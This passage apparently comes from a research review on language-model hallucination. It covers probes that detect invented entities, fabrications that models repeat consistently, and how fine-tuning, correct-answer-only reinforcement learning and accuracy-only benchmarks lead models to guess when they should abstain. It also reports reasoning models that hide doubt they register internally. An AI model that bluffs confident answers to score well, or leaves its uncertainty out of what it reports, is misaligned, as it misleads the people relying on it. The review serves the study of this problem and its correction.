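is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself doesn't change.

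How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer. If a model replies that the capital of South Carolina is "Columbia, a hub for government, culture, and education", the probe should read the state at "Columbia" rather than at the end of the sentence. For an acronym, it should read the state at the words of the expansion.

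They also found that a probe trained on one set of questions often did badly on another, unless the two required similar skills. They concluded that models have several separate signals for different kinds of correctness rather than one general signal for truth. A probe may also learn a shortcut. If most of the wrong answers in its training set concern little-known films, it can score well by detecting questions about such films, but this won't help it identify wrong answers in arithmetic.

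Farquhar and colleagues' probe also performed poorly. Its average AUROC was only 0.687, well below that of semantic entropy, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions. However, the probe was a weak version because it had 400 training questions per set and read the model's final state instead of the answer tokens.

### Detecting invented names in long answers

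Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained much stronger probes to flag invented people, dates, citations and other entities while a model was still writing a long answer. They wrote more than 20,000 prompts that invite such detail, including requests for references and questions about court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each response, searched the web for them and labelled each as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The team trained its main probes on about 25,000 labelled responses from five open models.

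The labels contain many errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the team planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The team also counted entities marked "not enough information" as invented, so real but obscure names that a web search can't confirm would train the probe to treat obscurity as fabrication. This is a particular risk with rare acronyms.

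The researchers tried a linear probe, which follows the formula above, and a LoRA probe, which also adds small trainable adjustments to the model's weights. These adjustments improve detection but can change what the model writes. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested.

| Test | Average token probability | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
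| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical or mathematical questions, so these results suggest that probes can transfer. The mathematics result is especially surprising because the training labels covered only names and similar details. Probes also transferred better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short ones, but probes trained on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones. On short trivia questions, simple measures can also be enough. For the same model, the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

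Even the best probe makes many mistakes. Suppose an answer names 100 entities and 20 of them are invented. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the real ones, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B would catch about 14 of the 20 and also flag 8 real ones. Semantic entropy would catch about 8 at the same false-flag rate. Obeso and colleagues say the probes are not reliable enough to deploy. When they used one to stop the model from answering SimpleQA questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

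The probes also worked on text written by other models. The team passed one model's responses through a second model and probed the second model's internal states. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the second model had written the responses itself.

### Correct answers that a model does not give

A probe estimates whether an answer is wrong, but it is harder to find the right answer inside a model that has given a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tried this in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, using questions about people, books and other subjects on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A revised version of the paper corrects an error in how the first version read the models' final states, so figures from the first version are unreliable.

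The researchers looked at each model's internal state just before it began its answer. One of their tools, the logit lens, takes the state at an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, which turns a state into token scores. The result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The researchers called an answer readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys were other birthplaces.

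When a model did not favour the right first token, the logit lens could still identify that token in 23% to 42% of cases, depending on the model, and a trained probe could in 27% to 31%. With eight decoys, a random pick would succeed 11% of the time, and a control probe trained on random labels succeeded 10% to 15% of the time. So models sometimes represent the right answer internally when they give a wrong one, but each tool on its own missed it in most cases. The tools also disagreed about which answers were readable, and all three tools succeeded in only 10% to 16% of cases.

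Ruscio and Thompson then raised the final score of the right token to the level typical of the model's successes. The model began its answer with the right token 83% to 92% of the time, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases. The researchers had to know the answer to choose which token to raise, so this result does not show that the model knew it. Readable answers were no easier to recover than the others, and in matched comparisons they were somewhat harder.

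Questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another provide better evidence of hidden knowledge. Researchers copied the internal state about three-quarters of the way through the network from the successful prompt into the failing one. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. These errors are slips in Kim and colleagues' sense. If a model invents an acronym expansion without any knowledge of the real one, copying its internal state between prompts should not recover the correct answer.

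Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable answer as something the model believes. Their test would also need stricter decoys if it were applied to acronyms. All the decoys for PGGB would have to begin with P, or a tool could pass just by detecting the first letter.

### Fabrications that repeat

If all ten samples in the PGGB example had been "Pan-Genome Gene Browser", the semantic entropy would have been zero, the same as for DNA. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as the answer the model gave without randomness. They measured how well different methods separated correct answers from consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters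 on two sets of questions.

| Method | Consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe plus a second model's internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails here partly by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which all samples agreed. The drop for probes is more informative because each probe had the same number of wrong answers to learn from in both conditions. It shows that consistent errors look more like correct answers inside these models. Orgad and colleagues similarly found that a classifier trained to recognise the questions a model consistently got wrong reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67.

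Larger models do not seem to make fewer consistent errors. In the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 or 3 billion parameters to about 70 billion, while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore more likely to be ones that sampling misses.

Some of these errors may be popular misconceptions learned from the training text rather than fabrications. Tan and colleagues suggest this possibility but did not establish what caused the errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain of its answer. Its "uninformed guess" category, for errors made with high certainty and no knowledge, includes both learned falsehoods and confident inventions.

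Most of the detailed evidence on high-certainty errors comes from cases where the model knew the answer, not from fabrications. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that models with 7 to 27 billion parameters reliably answered correctly, then added distracting text until the models got them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty level that best separated right answers from wrong ones, whether certainty was measured by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens or semantic entropy. One of the added texts told the model that guessing was better than not answering, so the figures do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

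Models repeatedly suggest the same invented package names, which is more direct evidence that fabrications can recur. A model could also repeat a wrong acronym expansion if it fitted the letters and field much better than any other.

A second model can catch some of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B gave a consistent wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. But Churilov's five models often invented the same package names, so a second model will be less useful when the error comes from a naming pattern both models share.

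### Whether a model knows that it does not know

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models are better than earlier work implied at knowing what they don't know, but that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". The joke implies that a signal of uncertainty is a kind of knowledge about the model's own ignorance. That is true only if the signal is about the model's own lack of knowledge and the model uses it.

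Semantic entropy is weak evidence that a model has information about its own uncertainty, because an outsider computes it from many separate runs. However, Obeso and colleagues cite work in which probes predicted semantic entropy from internal states alone, though they detected errors less well than the full method. A single run therefore contains some information about how much the answers vary across runs.

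Probes read the model's internal state, but they may be detecting something about the answer instead of a gap in the model's memory. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied this in 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They stopped information about the key words of the question from reaching the answer and checked whether the probe's output changed. It changed for some answers but stayed the same for others, even when the researchers removed the question altogether. The answers for which it stayed the same were more often wrong and more often about little-known subjects. With an obscure acronym, a probe may therefore be responding to whether "Perfect Guard Group Buy" looks like a real name.

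Their method may exaggerate the difference. Any answer probably looks less reliable without its question, so answers that the probe had already classified as wrong were unlikely to change groups. But the two groups also behaved differently in a further test that used only correct answers.

Results with second models also suggest that the signal does not come from a model's private knowledge of its own gaps. Obeso and colleagues' probes could judge text that another model had written, so they could not have been detecting the writer's uncertainty. Tan and colleagues tested probes on the consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe on the model's own states reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for one on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another company, and 0.87 for one on Llama 3.1 70B. The model's own states should have had a clear advantage if the signal came from private knowledge.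 *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) also rejects that explanation, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

Familiarity fits the phrase better, because it depends on the particular model's training and Gemma 2 used it to decline to answer. But a model's familiarity with a name doesn't show that it knows the expansion.

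Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger models use a signal of uncertainty. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than did the question's difficulty or topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern.

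However, GPT-4o made poor use of the signal. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% of its answers were correct when it could choose which questions to answer. If the AUROC of 0.90 holds for these questions, and confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, its accuracy would have been above 90% if it had answered the same number of questions but chosen those with the highest confidence.

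To test for a causal link, the team changed the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average state on low-confidence questions from its average state on high-confidence ones, then added or removed a small multiple of the difference. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The pushes were at most about 6% of the size of the internal state, far smaller than in the Gemma 2 experiment, so disruption of the whole model is a less likely explanation. But the team defined confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. Adding a difference that partly represents "answer instead of abstaining" would reduce abstention even if it had little to do with knowledge.

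Other models have a measurable signal of uncertainty but rarely abstain in response to it. The Bielik models distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly but still described the invented ones. In Obeso and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, although a probe on its internal states could have screened out many of the errors. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

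The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made the model abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%.

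## How fine-tuning and scoring reward guessing

Fine-tuning apparently taught Gemma 2 to decline questions about unfamiliar names. But developers can also make a model less likely to decline if they fine-tune it on facts it does not know, reward it only for right answers, or compare versions of it by accuracy alone.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. The writers often know facts the model has not learned. If an answer gives the correct expansion of PGGB, which the model has never seen, the example trains the model to expand acronyms it does not recognise. Researchers suspected that such examples teach models to make things up.

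In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, an older Google model. They took questions based on Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation, and sorted them by what the model already knew. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong.

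They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

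accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of the training examples are unknown to the model, it should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and 36.4% after learning both halves. The damage was worst when every training example was unknown. On questions the original model reliably got right, the fine-tuned model scored 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, and so does removing the unknown examples.

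Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the cause inside the model. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and further pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 of them. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions. When the questions about one attribute, such as university, all concerned the 1,000 people left out of pretraining, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people included in pretraining. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real Wikidata questions also fell.

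The fine-tuned model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer also fell. To test whether this caused the errors, Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the output of the attention layers during training. Errors became much less common, but attention to names fell even further on the Wikidata questions, so the drop in attention cannot fully explain the errors.

To repair this, they ended the training with facts the model already knew. When these made up 20% of the examples, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model fine-tuned only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped less. Most of these experiments used the small model and synthetic biographies, but the team checked its key findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

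The harm spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy dropped by 17% to 19% on questions worded much like the harmful training examples, but by only 6% to 7% on differently worded ones. Similarity in meaning made little difference. Nearly all questions about acronyms have the form "What does X stand for?", so training on unfamiliar expansions could damage a model's recall of familiar ones, although the researchers did not test acronyms.

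Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, suggest a different explanation, that new facts overwrite old facts about similar names. To test this, they taught models which countries invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with city-like names cut accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, compared with at most 4 points for a million facts about places with random identifiers.

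If fine-tuning had simply taught the model to answer regardless of what it knew, both sets should have done similar harm. To reduce the harm, Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then penalised later versions for moving away from that copy's output probabilities. With this penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

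All three studies scored models on facts the models had known before fine-tuning, and none measured abstention. They show that fine-tuning can replace knowledge with errors, but not that it makes a model more likely to guess about things it never knew. More direct evidence comes from Kang and colleagues (2024), who, according to Dang and colleagues, found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions imitate the responses it saw with unfamiliar examples in training. If those examples gave confident answers, the model tends to answer unfamiliar questions confidently too.

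### Reinforcement learning that pays only for right answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For math problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" then always earns 0, while a guess sometimes earns 1.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then asked the models questions that nobody could answer, such as maths problems with a missing quantity, or a question about where all aliens are located. All four models abstained less after training. On one set of maths problems,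 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% before training and 8% after.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur key information. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
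|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

Accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, though by as much as 10 on a set of only 40 problems. The smallest model barely changed on maths until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

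Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge is stronger than the reward supports. If a model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at q, and the chance that it can give the right answer at p, its expected reward is q for declining and p for answering. It gets no reward for declining a solvable problem that is too hard for it. Training on this reward therefore teaches a model to spot faulty questions, whereas the question of what PGGB stands for has an answer that the model doesn't know.

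Another weakness of the factual results is that every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined them all would have scored 100%. The team measured accuracy on solvable maths problems but not on answerable factual questions, which would have shown whether models declined too often. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem, so training probably rewarded models for declining some problems they could have solved.

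*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of 20 models on 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or outdated answers, and others omit a necessary detail. "What does PGGB stand for?" would fit the benchmark's category for questions with unclear intent. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

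Making models larger had almost no effect on recall, but training them to reason lowered it. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 had recall 24% lower on average than the models they were built from. Both learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each training stage, allows a more direct test. Its abstention improved in most categories during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then got worse when it was rewarded for verifiably correct answers.

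More time to reason did not improve abstention either. As Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level or fell. Its reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out, and sometimes invented details missing from the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem was unsolvable but did not abstain. The finding in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also suggests that long reasoning contributes to the failure to abstain.

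More recent work has found the same kind of harm outside question answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes experiments in which Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks for which no suitable tool was available. Reinforcement learning on school maths made the models more likely to call a tool anyway, even though the training had involved no tools. Telling the models not to call unsuitable tools helped only slightly, and further training on preferred responses reduced the errors but made the models less useful.

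But reasoning models can keep the ability to abstain. GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, declined most SimpleQA questions. Its developers must have rewarded or selected for something besides correct answers, which complicates the argument that scoring makes hallucinations persist.

### The argument about accuracy scores

In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai's co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The preprint and Kalai and colleagues' later paper argue that this has not happened because of how developers measure progress. Their argument has three premises:

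1. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing never scores worse than abstaining.
2. Most of the leading benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading.
3. Developers optimise their models for those benchmarks.

If all three are true, development favours models that guess when they are unsure.

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a blind guess among 10,000 possible expansions of PGGB earns an average of 0.0001 points, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a model believes about the answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

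That advantage varies a great deal. As Ravikumar points out, a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average. A blind guess on an open question usually earns far less, as shown by another run of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, in which Kalai and colleagues told the model that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess.

| SimpleQA result | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
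|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini once it was told to guess, so its earlier, lower score was due to abstaining rather than a lack of knowledge. Guessing raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points, which is almost ten new wrong answers for each new right one. Only about 9% of the answers that replaced abstentions were correct, so most of the abstentions were justified. An accuracy score does not show the increase in errors.

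Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Bluffing may therefore score better than "I don't know" on WildBench too.

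Humanity's Last Exam also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This does not discourage guessing, because a model that always gives wrong answers with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score. Using a model to grade a test can reward guessing even more, because these graders sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

Ten tests are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. HELM, which runs another leaderboard, has hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Most of the ten also cover maths, code, reasoning or following instructions, so a habit of guessing would have to carry over from those tasks to obscure facts. Shi and colleagues found that training on maths problems alone made their models abstain less on unanswerable factual questions, which suggests that the habit can carry over.

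The premise that developers use test scores to shape their models has the weakest support. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use scores to choose data, model designs and training methods, and point out that Google and OpenAI publish their models' scores on many of these tests. But publishing a score does not show how much it influenced the model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA questions and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%, although their developers faced the same leaderboards. Accuracy scores may push every developer towards guessing, but they do not determine how often a model guesses.

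Google's own models differ even more. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 featured SimpleQA accuracy, which SimpleQA's designers had not meant as the headline measure. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, as Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. When OpenAI announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, it argued that a separate hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of tests that reward guessing. Google's change may count against that claim, since AA-Omniscience is a separate test. It could also support the broader argument that developers respond to whatever a prominent test rewards. It is hard to tell which without knowing why Google changed its training.

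### Stating the penalty in the question

The usual way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. With a closed rubric, where the penalty is not stated, the model has to guess how the grader will treat errors and abstentions.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

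p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

so a model should answer only if it is more than t sure. The table applies the rule to two imaginary acronym expansions, one with a 40% chance of being right and one with an 80% chance.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.60 |
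| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −1.00 |

The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead, with 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because it is easier to follow. If t is 0.75, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

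In February 2026, researchers used SimpleQA to test whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. They ran the test with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the safeguard, the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average score per question without and then with this check.

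| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Penalty of 1, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Penalty of 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

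The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also lowered accuracy by 10 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it raised the other three models' scores too.

The check also improves scores when the models are not told about the penalty (second column). Most of the reversal therefore comes from penalising errors, which is an old idea, rather than from telling the models about the penalty. Telling them also helped, because they adjusted to it. Without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told that errors would lose a point.

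The gains under open-rubric accuracy call for similar caution. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The third column therefore shows that a second attempt improves accuracy slightly, not that a safeguard based on abstention does.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A model that could accurately estimate its chances of being right could avoid this by answering only when they were above the threshold. These models answered too often even when the question stated the penalty for an error. Changing the scoring cannot correct this unless developers also train the models to estimate their confidence more accurately.

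### Whether better scoring would be enough

People who ask what PGGB stands for rarely state the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede this and that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in that respect. They also note that the right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym expansion does less harm than a wrong elevator capacity limit. A model could do well on open rubrics at every penalty and still choose a poor confidence threshold for answering when no penalty is stated.

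A test can instead penalise wrong answers without announcing the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for commercial assistants that answer from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so an assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. This kind of test measures how the product behaves for a customer, whereas a test that announces its penalty measures whether a model can change its behaviour when told. Both seem useful, and a model that did well on only one would still have a serious weakness.

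*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, so rewarding abstention can only teach it to say "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Gemma 2, in which removing an internal signal for unknown names made the model decline much less often. It also fits poorly with GPT-5-mini's abstentions, since the model would have answered about nine in ten of those questions incorrectly. The objection is stronger for errors that a model makes consistently, because its internal states for these errors look more like those for correct answers.

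In its announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI disputes the claim that only larger models can avoid hallucinations, because recognizing one's limits can sometimes be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. The example also implies that partial knowledge, which is common with obscure acronyms, makes abstention harder.

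Other critics doubt that companies will change their tests. *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, questions why companies competing for customers would adopt scoring that exposes their products' flaws. It also argues that models will keep failing in situations unlike their training data, where they may not detect that anything is missing. A reader commenting below the article dismisses the paper as "a giant cope" that blames the evaluations instead of the technology.

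Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting hallucination as a fixable problem of incentives. That interest matters mainly for the claim that benchmarks drive development, because the evidence that would settle the claim is inside the companies. The arithmetic of guessing doesn't depend on who presents it, and anyone can check a benchmark's scoring rules.

Ravikumar supports reforming benchmarks but distinguishes three decisions that the argument tends to conflate: what a company rewards in training, which model it releases, and how cautious it makes the finished product. A leaderboard mainly influences the choice of model. It affects training directly only when developers also train on the benchmark, as they often do with school maths problems. Ravikumar credits separate honesty training with narrowing the gap in deployed models. Such training could explain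 why Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini abstained so often even though the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining.

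## Training a model to state how confident it is

Researchers have trained or prompted models to give a percentage with each answer, such as "PanGenome Graph Builder, 70%", as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Confidence calibration measures how closely these percentages match how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 different answers at 70%, about 70 of them are correct. Pretraining produces a separate kind of calibration, which concerns the probabilities the model assigns to the text itself.

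### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

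Brier score = average of (q − c)²

Lower is better for both. Accuracy is separate, and so is AUROC, which measures how well the stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The table compares three imaginary models that each expand 100 acronyms and get 50 right. The first always states 50% confidence. The second states 90% for 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are right. The third gives the same answers as the second but states 99% instead of 90% and 80% instead of 10%.

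| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% or 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% or 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help a reader decide which 50 expansions to discard. The third is badly calibrated but ranks its answers as well as the second, so a reader who learned to distrust any answer given a confidence below 99% could still use it.

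Models can also express doubt in words. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for a match between the confidence a model expresses, in words or numbers, and its internal uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give conflicting answers. A model that gives the same invented expansion of PGGB ten times and calls it certain is faithful in this sense but badly calibrated. Hedged wording is harder to check than a percentage because a phrase like "I might be mistaken" does not give a probability of error. If a model adds that phrase to every answer, the phrase is no more informative than a constant 50%.

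### Early work on whether models know an answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model read a question and one of its own answers, then judged whether the answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples.

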